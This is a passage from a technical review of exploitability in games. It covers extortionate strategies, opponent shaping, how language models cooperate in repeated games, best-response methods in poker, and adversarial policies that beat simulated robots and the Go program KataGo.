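Extortion fails if the opponent refuses to go along with it. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Press and Dyson show that it belongs to the same family of policies, with a factor of 1, and so enforces equal scores. The only scores that satisfy both players' relations are 1 each, whereas the extorter would have earned 3 a round by cooperating. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it at a cost to both. Refusal may persuade an extorter that is paying attention to lower its factor, but it achieves nothing against a program that nobody will update.

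Extorters also do badly in an evolving population, where successful policies spread. Two extorters that meet earn 1 each, since each demands more than the other. In a population almost entirely of extorters with a factor of 3, a rare unconditional cooperator earns about 1.91, more than the extorters around it. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews earlier work and also describes extortionate strategies as evolutionarily unstable.

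*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer players that used either extortionate or generous policies. The extortionate policy earned more than the generous one when the match was long and the people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extorters averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may see less point in resisting a program than in resisting a person who might relent, which would fit Press and Dyson's argument.

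### Shaping how an opponent learns

The extorter leaves its opponent to discover that cooperation pays. In *opponent shaping*, an agent deliberately takes account of how its own policy will affect the other's next learning step. Let $x$ and $y$ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, with payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$. An ordinary learner moves a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises its own payoff:

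$$y' = y + \alpha \nabla_y u_2(x, y).$$

A shaper chooses $x$ to do well against $y'$ rather than $y$. For a small step, its objective is approximately

$$u_1(x, y) + \alpha\, \nabla_y u_1(x, y) \cdot \nabla_y u_2(x, y).$$

The second term is positive when the change that benefits the learner also benefits the shaper, so the shaper favours policies under which both benefit from the same change.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, the shaper can't achieve this by cooperating, because the learner always gains by defecting more. It can in the repeated game, where the learner loses at most 2 points in the current round by cooperating and gains at least 3 if the shaper cooperates in the next. If the shaper reacts only to the learner's last move, and is at least 67 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, self-interest leads the learner to cooperate. A shaper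 can use this influence to reach a fair or an extortionate outcome.

For this calculation, the shaper needs the learner's payoffs and learning rule, and it may get either wrong. If both agents are shapers, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner.

Press and Dyson describe a more direct kind of control. A player that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes, in the same order as before, holds its opponent's average score at exactly 2 whatever the opponent does. Other probabilities can hold it at any level from 1 to 3. By switching between levels, the player could reward any pattern in the opponent's last thousand moves and so train the opponent to produce it. It would have to switch slowly, because averages take time to show. The player can't fix its own score this way.

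An optimiser that looks only one step ahead can miss plans like the one in Deng and colleagues' game, where the optimiser earned nothing for 500 rounds to set up the next 500. They describe finding the best plan as a steering problem, because a mean-based learner's next choice depends on the running totals of its actions, and every move by the optimiser shifts those totals. They left open how to find the best plan.

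Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a payoff within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the optimiser knows all the payoffs and the learner's exact rule. The result covers a broad class of mean-based learners, including multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes. By contrast, *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that computing the Stackelberg policy is easy.

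This worst-case result concerns games whose number of actions grows with the length of the match, so it gives little protection to a learner in a small game. Two blocks of moves were enough to exploit the learner with three actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimiser hardly needs to plan in zero-sum games. If it best-responds each round to the learner's current probabilities, it earns at least the game value, and the learner's regret bound limits how much any other plan could add.

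### Language models in repeated games

A language model playing a repeated game usually isn't trained between rounds. It chooses each action based on the history of the match, so an opponent can exploit any pattern in how it responds to that history.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all of which are now old. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its opponent defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the opponent cooperated in every later round. Most changes to the wording didn't alter this behavior, but GPT-4 started forgiving defections when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

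An adversary can easily predict a policy this unforgiving but can gain little by exploiting it. In this experiment, each player gets 8 points per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Over ten rounds, an adversary that defected in every round would earn 55 points. One that waited until the last round to defect would earn 82, only 2 more than by cooperating throughout.

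GPT-4 was just as inflexible in a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. Two players choose between football and ballet and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. Football gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and ballet does the reverse. When its partner alternated between the two, GPT-4 always chose the option that gave it more points, so they matched in only half the rounds. When asked, GPT-4 could still predict the alternation correctly from round 5, and it began alternating too when the researchers had it make a prediction before each move.

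GPT-4 always chooses football, which Akata and colleagues call a flaw. Against a partner that alternates, it is one, because GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and could have had 8.5. But an adversary that worked out this habit would do best by choosing football too, which would earn it 7 points a round and give GPT-4 the full 10.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. In Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the version that predicted their moves before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores against the two versions did not clearly differ.

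*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives cooperation rates for three of the models, pooled over several games in which players can cooperate.

| Model | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
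| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

Each pattern suggests a different reply in the prisoner's dilemma. An adversary facing Claude Opus 4.6 could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when Claude often still cooperates and can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro always defects in the last round, so an adversary that expects this loses nothing by also defecting in round 9. An adversary has no reason to cooperate with GPT-5 Nano. Affonso also found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which rewards opponents for defecting.

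These rates are rough because the nine frontier models played each game only once against each opponent. They also faced only scripted opponents, while the 16 other models played one another as well, so comparing the two groups' overall cooperation mixes differences in the models with differences in their opponents. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's behaviour, since it defected even after its opponents cooperated. The two parts of the study should total about 57,900 trials, but Affonso reports 51,906.

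An adversary can't safely assume that what it has learned about one model holds for its successor. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An adversary that studied a model under one prompt might also misjudge the same model under another. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three other models in the prisoner's dilemma and found that changing the format of the player's persona description in the prompt led to statistically significant differences in cooperation and payoffs.

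## Measuring exploitability

Developers usually judge a program by having it play other programs, but these matches can fail to reveal how exploitable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player and a player who always throws rock break even against each other on average, although the equilibrium player's exploitability is 0 and the other player's is 1.

Ratings based on match results don't measure exploitability either. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Suppose four players enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament. One always throws rock, one always paper and one always scissors, and the fourth plays the equilibrium strategy. Each of the first three beats one opponent, loses to another and breaks even with the equilibrium player, so all four get the same rating. Elo then predicts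 an even match between rock and paper, although paper always wins. In their 2026 work on general game-playing algorithms, Li and colleagues use AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization, two rating methods that allow for such cycles. The results still depend on who enters, so an exploitable program can rank highly if no entrant attacks its weakness.

A fixed conversion factor can't correct for this. In the experiments by Timbers and colleagues, the near-equilibrium program took less than a third of the available winnings from the A2C agent in Leduc poker but more than 80% in Liar's Dice. In limit Texas hold'em, where researchers can compute exact exploitability, Moravčík and colleagues describe its relationship to match results as indiscernible.

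### Exact best responses

In a small game, a program can find the best response by working backwards from the end. At each of the adversary's decisions, it considers every history $h$ that the adversary can't tell apart from the others, and values each action $a$ as

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h \in s} w(h)\,V(ha).$$

Here $s$ is the situation as the adversary sees it, $w(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to $h$, and $V(ha)$ is the adversary's payoff from taking action $a$ at $h$ and playing optimally afterwards. The program keeps the action with the highest value, then repeats the calculation one decision earlier.

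A one-bet poker game shows the calculation. Both players put in one chip. The opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and the adversary's hand beats only the weak one. The opponent may bet one more chip, which the adversary can call or fold to. If the opponent doesn't bet, they compare hands. Suppose the opponent bets all its strong hands and a fifth of its weak ones. It then bets with a strong hand in 1/2 of all deals and with a weak hand in 1/10. Folding to a bet contributes $-1/2 - 1/10 = -0.6$ to the adversary's average result per deal, and calling contributes $-2 \times 1/2 + 2 \times 1/10 = -0.8$, so the adversary should fold. It also wins a chip in the 40% of deals in which the opponent doesn't bet, so its average result is −0.2 chips per deal.

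The adversary can't see which hand the opponent holds, so it has to make the same choice against both. A program that mistakenly chose separately for each would fold to strong hands and call weak ones, averaging +0.1, which is more than any legal player could earn.

Exploitability is measured from the game value, which *linear programming* can find. This is a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. If the opponent always bets its strong hands and bets a fraction $b$ of its weak ones, the adversary averages $-b$ by folding to bets and $-1/2 + b/2$ by calling. The opponent wants the smallest $m$ such that

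$$m \ge -b, \qquad m \ge -\tfrac12 + \tfrac b2, \qquad 0 \le b \le 1.$$

The solution is $b = 1/3$ and $m = -1/3$. The opponent in the example therefore bluffs too rarely, and its exploitability is $-0.2 + 1/3$, or about 0.13 chips a hand.

Linear programming can also find a best response directly, since the adversary's payoff is linear once the opponent's policy is fixed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) covers a version for games with several moves, called the sequence form. The sequence form uses one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, which avoids listing every complete plan.

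Both methods have to cover the whole game. Timbers and colleagues can compute a best response in Leduc poker in 30 microseconds. They call an exact calculation barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$, too many for an exact calculation.

### Local best response

*Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed *local best response* (LBR), an adversary for no-limit poker that plays well enough to expose large weaknesses without searching the game. LBR requires the probability that the opponent takes each action with every possible hand.

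There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. At the start of each deal, LBR rules out those that contain its own cards and assigns equal probability to the rest. Whenever the opponent acts, LBR updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, without approximation. It multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the opponent would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

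When its own turn comes, LBR deals out every possible set of remaining table cards to find its probability $w$ of winning a showdown. It assumes that after its next action both players will check and call until the end. If the pot is $P$ and calling costs $c$, then calling is worth

$$wP - (1-w)c,$$

compared with zero for folding. For a bet of $a$, LBR also works out the probability $f$ that the opponent folds immediately, and its own chance $w'$ of beating the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

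$$fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

LBR takes the action with the highest value. For example, suppose the pot is 10, LBR has nothing to call, and it wins half the time. Checking is worth 5. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time and leaves LBR with a 30% chance of winning against the remaining hands, the bet is worth $6 + 0.4 \times (6 - 7) = 5.6$, so LBR bets.

LBR often bets too soon because it looks only one action ahead. The best way to beat a player who always calls is to wait for the last card and then bet everything if ahead. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won 34 when it could bet from the start, because it went all in as soon as it was a slight favourite. It won 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two betting rounds.

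They then ran LBR against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and one large program of a different design, called Full Cards. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The 95% margins of error range from 37 to 152. For comparison, a player that folds every hand loses 750.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
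|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Local best response (LBR), using the options that worked best against each competition program, won more than four times what the program would have lost by folding every hand. Two of these programs, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 milli-big-blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling also invited the makers of the winning program to take part, but they couldn't do so in time.

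Most of the loss came from how these programs simplify the cards. To make the game small enough to solve, they group similar hands and play every hand in a group the same way. When LBR could use only bet sizes that the Hyperborean programs were built to handle, it still won 4,743 and 4,789 from them, so unfamiliar bets weren't the main problem.

Full Cards doesn't group hands, but its strategy covers only four actions: folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. It also played with stacks of 100 big blinds. Within those four actions, an exact best response wins 90 from it, yet LBR lost 536. When LBR used other bet sizes, which Full Cards has to round to the nearest one in its strategy, it won 2,403. Someone who had tested only the four actions might have concluded that Full Cards was very hard to exploit.

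The table also shows that LBR can do worse with more options. It won 1,048 from the older Hyperborean when limited to folding and calling, but only 619 with 56 bet sizes available from the start. Extra options could never hurt a true best response, since it could ignore them, so the drop must come from LBR's shortsightedness.

### What LBR found in later programs

DeepStack, the program built by Moravčík and colleagues, works out a new strategy at each decision from the actual cards and bets instead of looking up a simplified situation. They tested it against LBR with four sets of options, and LBR lost every time, by between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind a hand. They list the lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability as zero, since exploitability can't be negative, and say the result doesn't prove the program is flawless.

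Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, report a similar result for an agent they trained by reinforcement learning. LBR lost about 336 a hand to it over 40,000 hands, which they take as a sign of low exploitability. This is weak evidence, because LBR lost even more to Full Cards before LBR had the right bet sizes, and the paper doesn't say which sizes LBR tried against the new agent. The paper's evaluation protocol also recommends training an adversary by reinforcement learning, which might have found more to exploit.

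The DeepStack results are more convincing because they cover several sets of options, including the ones that beat Full Cards. They show that DeepStack doesn't have the flaws that made its predecessors lose thousands, but they can't show how much a better adversary would win.

### Learning a best response

An adversary can also learn by practice, because a frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment. The *approximate best response* method of Timbers and colleagues combines practice with search, much as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing itself. The main difference is that this adversary always plays the same opponent.

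At each decision, the adversary draws a possible set of hidden cards according to their current probabilities and simulates a continuation of the game. A neural network suggests promising actions and estimates the result if the simulation stops before the end of the game. The adversary repeats this many times (800 in the poker experiments) and averages the results over the cards drawn. It chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one. After playing some games, it trains the network to predict the search's choices and the final results, which improves the next round of searches.

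Timbers and colleagues tested the method on opponents whose exact NashConv they knew. NashConv here is the sum of the winnings in both seats, as in the first section.

| Game | Opponent | Exact | Learned adversary | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | |
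| Hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Against the player who always calls, the learned adversary missed almost a third of the available winnings, while LBR did well because its assumption about future play was exactly right. Against the random player, LBR missed more than a third and the learned adversary found nearly all of them. Taking the better of the two results for each hold'em opponent gives a figure within about 1% of the exact one, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of adversary.

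The hold'em figures aren't comparable with those of Lisý and Bowling. The game is called no-limit in the text but limit in the table's caption, and a player who always calls loses far less here than the 50 big blinds a hand that Lisý and Bowling calculated.

Learning also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation. For the experiments with large games, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. However, the method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game in which the adversary can keep track of the hidden possibilities.

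In chess, the adversary learned to beat a copy of AlphaZero that had trained for 50,000 steps, but it failed against copies with 100,000 steps or more. Those later copies were still not close to perfect, since even with search the program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5 of its difficulty settings. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed because it never won a game by chance, so it had no successes to learn from. In Go, the adversary learned to win by exploiting how computer Go scores a finished game. It took much longer to learn this when the program searched more before each move.

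### Recent uses

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an adversary to test Solly, their program for Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private hand of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. On each turn, a player must raise the bid or challenge it. If the final bid is correct, the bidder wins one unit from every other player. Otherwise, the bidder pays each of them one unit. Solly plays a reduced version with three digits per hand, each from 1 to 3.

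Dewey and colleagues trained the adversary, a small neural network, for a million steps with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In the three-player game, they trained a separate adversary for each seat, and each played against two frozen copies of Solly. The adversary earned about 1.0 units a round against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round.

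Part of that decline could be because the adversary was too small to find subtler weaknesses. To check, Dewey and colleagues trained another adversary with hidden layers four times as large, and it earned no more. This suggests that network size wasn't the limit, though a longer run or a method other than DQN might do better.

In the two-player game, the adversary beat Solly by 0.12 units a hand over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.03. Experienced human players beat Solly by 0.04 units a hand over 100 hands, but the standard error was 0.10, so Solly could be slightly better than they were or clearly worse. Solly beat o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by 0.09 units a hand. The matches against people and o3 alone would give little reason to suspect that a small network could learn to exploit Solly.

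Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studies a larger game. Legends of Code and Magic is a card game built for AI competitions, with around $2^{101}$ possible hidden states at the start of a battle. That is too many to list, so neither LBR nor the method of Timbers and colleagues can keep exact probabilities for them.

The reigning champion, ByteRL, is a neural network that chooses its moves without searching. Rubin's agents sample what the opponent might hold and search for a turn that works well against all the samples. Rubin froze each agent and trained an adversary against it for 250 rounds of PPO, another common reinforcement-learning method, using a fixed set of 32 decks. Averaged over its last five evaluations, the adversary won 90.1% of games against ByteRL. It won 61.9% against an agent that drew 16 samples and 69.3% against one that drew 64.

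Rubin concludes that agents closely matched against each other can differ by 28 percentage points against a trained adversary, which won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against a searching agent. The evidence that these two agents were closely matched is the searching agent's 50.5% win rate against ByteRL, but Rubin measured it with different settings. In that test, the searching agent sampled 64 possibilities and knew nothing about its opponent's deck, while in the attacks the agents knew the opponent's full list of cards. Knowing the list raised the searching agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6% in another test, so it may have been somewhat stronger than ByteRL in the attacks. That wouldn't account for much of the gap, and the general conclusion probably stands.

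The comparison between the two searching agents is less reliable, because Rubin trained only one adversary against each. The agent that sampled more was easier to beat, which would be surprising if the difference were real. Rubin didn't attack the competition version of the agent, which searches much more than either of these.

### Why the figures are lower bounds

If $x$ is the policy under test, $y$ is the adversary's policy and $v$ is the game value, then

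$$u(y, x) - v \;\le\; \max_{y'} u(y', x) - v.$$

The right-hand side is the exploitability of $x$. A best response wins at least as much on average as any legal adversary, so if an adversary's average winnings are large, $x$ must be highly exploitable. Small winnings may mean that $x$ is hard to exploit or only that the adversary is weak, and we can't tell which from the winnings alone.

The same problem affects comparisons. Moravčík and colleagues write that LBR found Act1 about 1,300 thousandths of a big blind less exploitable than Slumbot, but the highest figures for each program, 3,302 for Act1 and 4,020 for Slumbot, are only 718 apart. The LBR results show that Slumbot can lose at least 4,020, but they don't rule out Act1 losing more than that. Showing that Act1 is less exploitable would require an upper limit on its losses.

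An exact best response provides such a limit, and theory sometimes does. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network DeepStack uses to value future positions has an error below $\epsilon$, and the program runs $T$ rounds of calculation at each decision, its exploitability is below

$$k_1 \epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

for two constants that depend on the game. But to play at a normal speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and this voids the guarantee. Its low exploitability in practice rests on the failure of the adversaries that people have tried.

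An adversary's figure isn't even a lower bound if the adversary can cheat, for example because its training code accidentally reveals hidden cards.

### What to report

A reader who sees only "our adversary won 0.25 a round" can't tell how hard anyone looked for a better one. The studies above vary in how much they disclose:

| Study | What the adversary knew or could use | Effort | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
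| Lisý and Bowling | Action probabilities for every hand | 100,000 hands per setting, no training | Several menus of bets |
| Timbers and colleagues, chess | The opponent's network, but not its search | 68 chips for a day | Three runs |
| Dewey and colleagues | Play against frozen copies | 1 million steps per seat | Two network sizes, one algorithm |
| Rubin | Play against a frozen agent, on 32 decks | 250 rounds of training | One run per agent |

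An adversary that can read its opponent's probabilities is likely to find more weaknesses than one that can only play against it, so it is the better choice for estimating exploitability. An adversary that can only play gives a better idea of what an outsider could discover. In chess, Timbers and colleagues used an adversary with an intermediate level of access. It planned against the opponent's raw network but then played against the network with search added, so its plans assumed a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

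To show how much effort it takes to exploit an opponent, a curve of the adversary's winnings over training is more useful than a single total. Rubin's adversary passed 90% against ByteRL within 50 rounds, which suggests that the weakness is easy to find. When a curve flattens at a low level, the adversary may have reached the limit of what anyone could win, or it may be stuck, as it was in chess. Testing the same adversary on an opponent with a known weakness helps to separate these cases. If it can't find that weakness, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that none exist.

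Several training runs are necessary because the result depends partly on luck. Each run gives a lower bound on exploitability, so the best adversary provides the strongest evidence, while the spread between runs shows how reliably the method finds the weakness. Averaging the runs would understate the exploitability that the best adversary has already shown. Researchers should choose that adversary on one set of games and measure its winnings on another, because otherwise they will tend to pick one that was merely lucky. Rubin's adversary peaked at 97.0% against ByteRL, but the average of 90.1% from the end of training is the safer figure.

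Confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from luck in the test games, so playing more games doesn't make up for having trained only one adversary. Over 1,000 games, an even match has a margin of about three percentage points each way. Rubin reduced this to one point for the match between the competition agent and ByteRL by fixing the number of games in advance at 10,000, and the agent won 51.35%. For a lower bound, the bottom of the interval matters most. Lisý and Bowling's claim that every competition program could lose more than 3,180 comes from Act1's 3,302 minus its margin of 122.

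It takes many poker hands for the luck of the cards to average out. One remedy is to play each deal twice with the seats reversed. Another, called AIVAT, estimates how much each card and each of the program's random choices helped or hurt, and subtracts that luck without biasing the average. In DeepStack's matches against professionals, AIVAT reduced the margin of error from 220 to 40 thousandths of a big blind.

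### More than two players, and shared interests

With three players, a policy can get a perfect exploitability score and still lose badly. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays one point to each of them. If all three choose at random with equal probability, nobody can gain by changing alone, so NashConv is zero. But if the second and third players switch to always choosing heads while the first keeps choosing at random, the first player is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. The other two could arrive at the same habit independently, without conspiring.

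The equilibrium guarantee is lost in games with more than two players. Schmid gives this as a reason to concentrate on two-player games. Dewey and colleagues give it as a reason to test Solly mainly in matches against strong human players, with the trained adversary as a second measure.

The adversary's 0.25 units a round also has to be read differently from a two-player figure, because in each seat it wins that amount from two copies of Solly, which lose 0.125 each on average. Three copies of Solly playing each other must average zero in total, so adding up the adversary's winnings over the three seats gives a NashConv of at least about 0.75. None of these figures limits what one copy could lose against two different opponents.

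When players' interests partly coincide, an agent's result can depend heavily on which equilibrium the others choose. In the Battle of the Sexes game from the previous section, two players who always choose football are in equilibrium, so neither can gain by deviating alone. But if the second player switches to ballet, the first player's payoff falls from 10 to 0. A zero gain from deviating is therefore little evidence that a player's payoff is secure.

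In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) present a method that plans for thousands of agents at once. They prove separate limits on how far the group's average reward falls short of the best possible and on how much a single agent could gain by deviating. Tests in such games likewise need to report both each agent's payoff and the gain from deviating, against several combinations of opponents. For Solly, that could mean training two adversaries together against one frozen copy and measuring how much the copy loses.

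## Adversaries trained against strong game-playing agents

An *adversarial policy* is trained to beat one particular frozen opponent. During training, it can play or query that opponent without limit, and it is rewarded only for winning. Training can therefore produce an adversary that wins without learning to play the game well, and researchers have produced such adversaries against several strong opponents.

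### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries for contests between simulated robots. The adversaries' opponents came from an earlier project, where they had trained against past versions of one another for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries could observe the opponents' actions but not the workings of their networks. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as any opponent, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

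In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker from the earlier project won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else. The table shows how often the blocker won.

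| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner falls because it sees the adversary, which is nearly harmless to a runner that can't see it. Seeing an ordinary blocker, by contrast, helps the runner. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls, since blockers that moved at random or went limp must also have been unfamiliar to the runner, yet they won less than 1% of games.

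The trick is harder to use in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others it won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary then controls only 15 of the numbers its opponent observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) reports that similar attacks work in simple, fully observed settings with few inputs.

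Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging because the new adversaries had to make physical contact and could no longer win just by being seen.

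### Training an adversary against KataGo

The robots were well below human ability, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Like the adversary that Timbers and colleagues built, the Go program KataGo chooses each move by searching ahead with a neural network that gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network on its own plays about as well as one of the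 top 100 players in Europe, and that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than any human.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Anyone who downloads the program has at least this much access. The attackers trained their adversary much as KataGo trained itself, but against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

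Wang and colleagues also changed the adversary's search so that, whenever a continuation reached KataGo's turn, it drew the next move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. Modelling KataGo's moves as the adversary's own, as a search can in self-play, would be badly wrong. The modified search still treated KataGo as if it never searched. They built a more faithful version that runs KataGo's whole search at each of those turns, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, which makes it impractical against anything but a very short search.

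An untrained network almost never beats KataGo, so the adversary would have had almost no wins to learn from, the same obstacle that Timbers and colleagues met in chess. Wang and colleagues therefore started with an early version of KataGo and moved to a later one each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest network, they gradually gave KataGo more search. The adversary could also learn something from its defeats, because networks of KataGo's type are trained to predict which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game.

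### The passing attack

The first adversary trained this way won by exploiting the scoring rules. Computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive and give a player an empty area only if no opposing stones touch it. Human players usually agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting.

The adversary secured one corner and left a few doomed stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as a human might when the game is clearly won. The adversary also passed, which ended the game. The corner counted for the adversary, but the area containing the stray stones counted for neither player.

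The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When KataGo searched with only 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, but an adversary that simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of games.

A human referee would have awarded these games to KataGo, but KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and was set to use them. It could have won under those rules by playing on and capturing the stray stones. The attack exposed a real mistake, but that mistake is little evidence of how well KataGo plays Go. Wang and colleagues fixed it easily by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

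### The cyclic attack

They then ran the training again against the patched program. The new adversary couldn't win by passing, so it learned to capture stones.

The adversary builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring at almost any time by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points around it and cannot be defended. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

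None of this depends on unusual scoring, because the stones are actually captured. The table gives results against the unpatched KataGo, with the adversary using 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have margins of error of more than ten percentage points, but the adversary clearly won more than half its games against a program that would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateur players. Giving it more than 600 visits didn't help it against KataGo, which suggests that it relies on KataGo's mistake rather than on reading further ahead.

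Wang and colleagues estimate that training their adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on a V100, an older graphics processor, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the share at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, because they use a higher estimate for KataGo.

The adversary was trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak would ordinarily win no games. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

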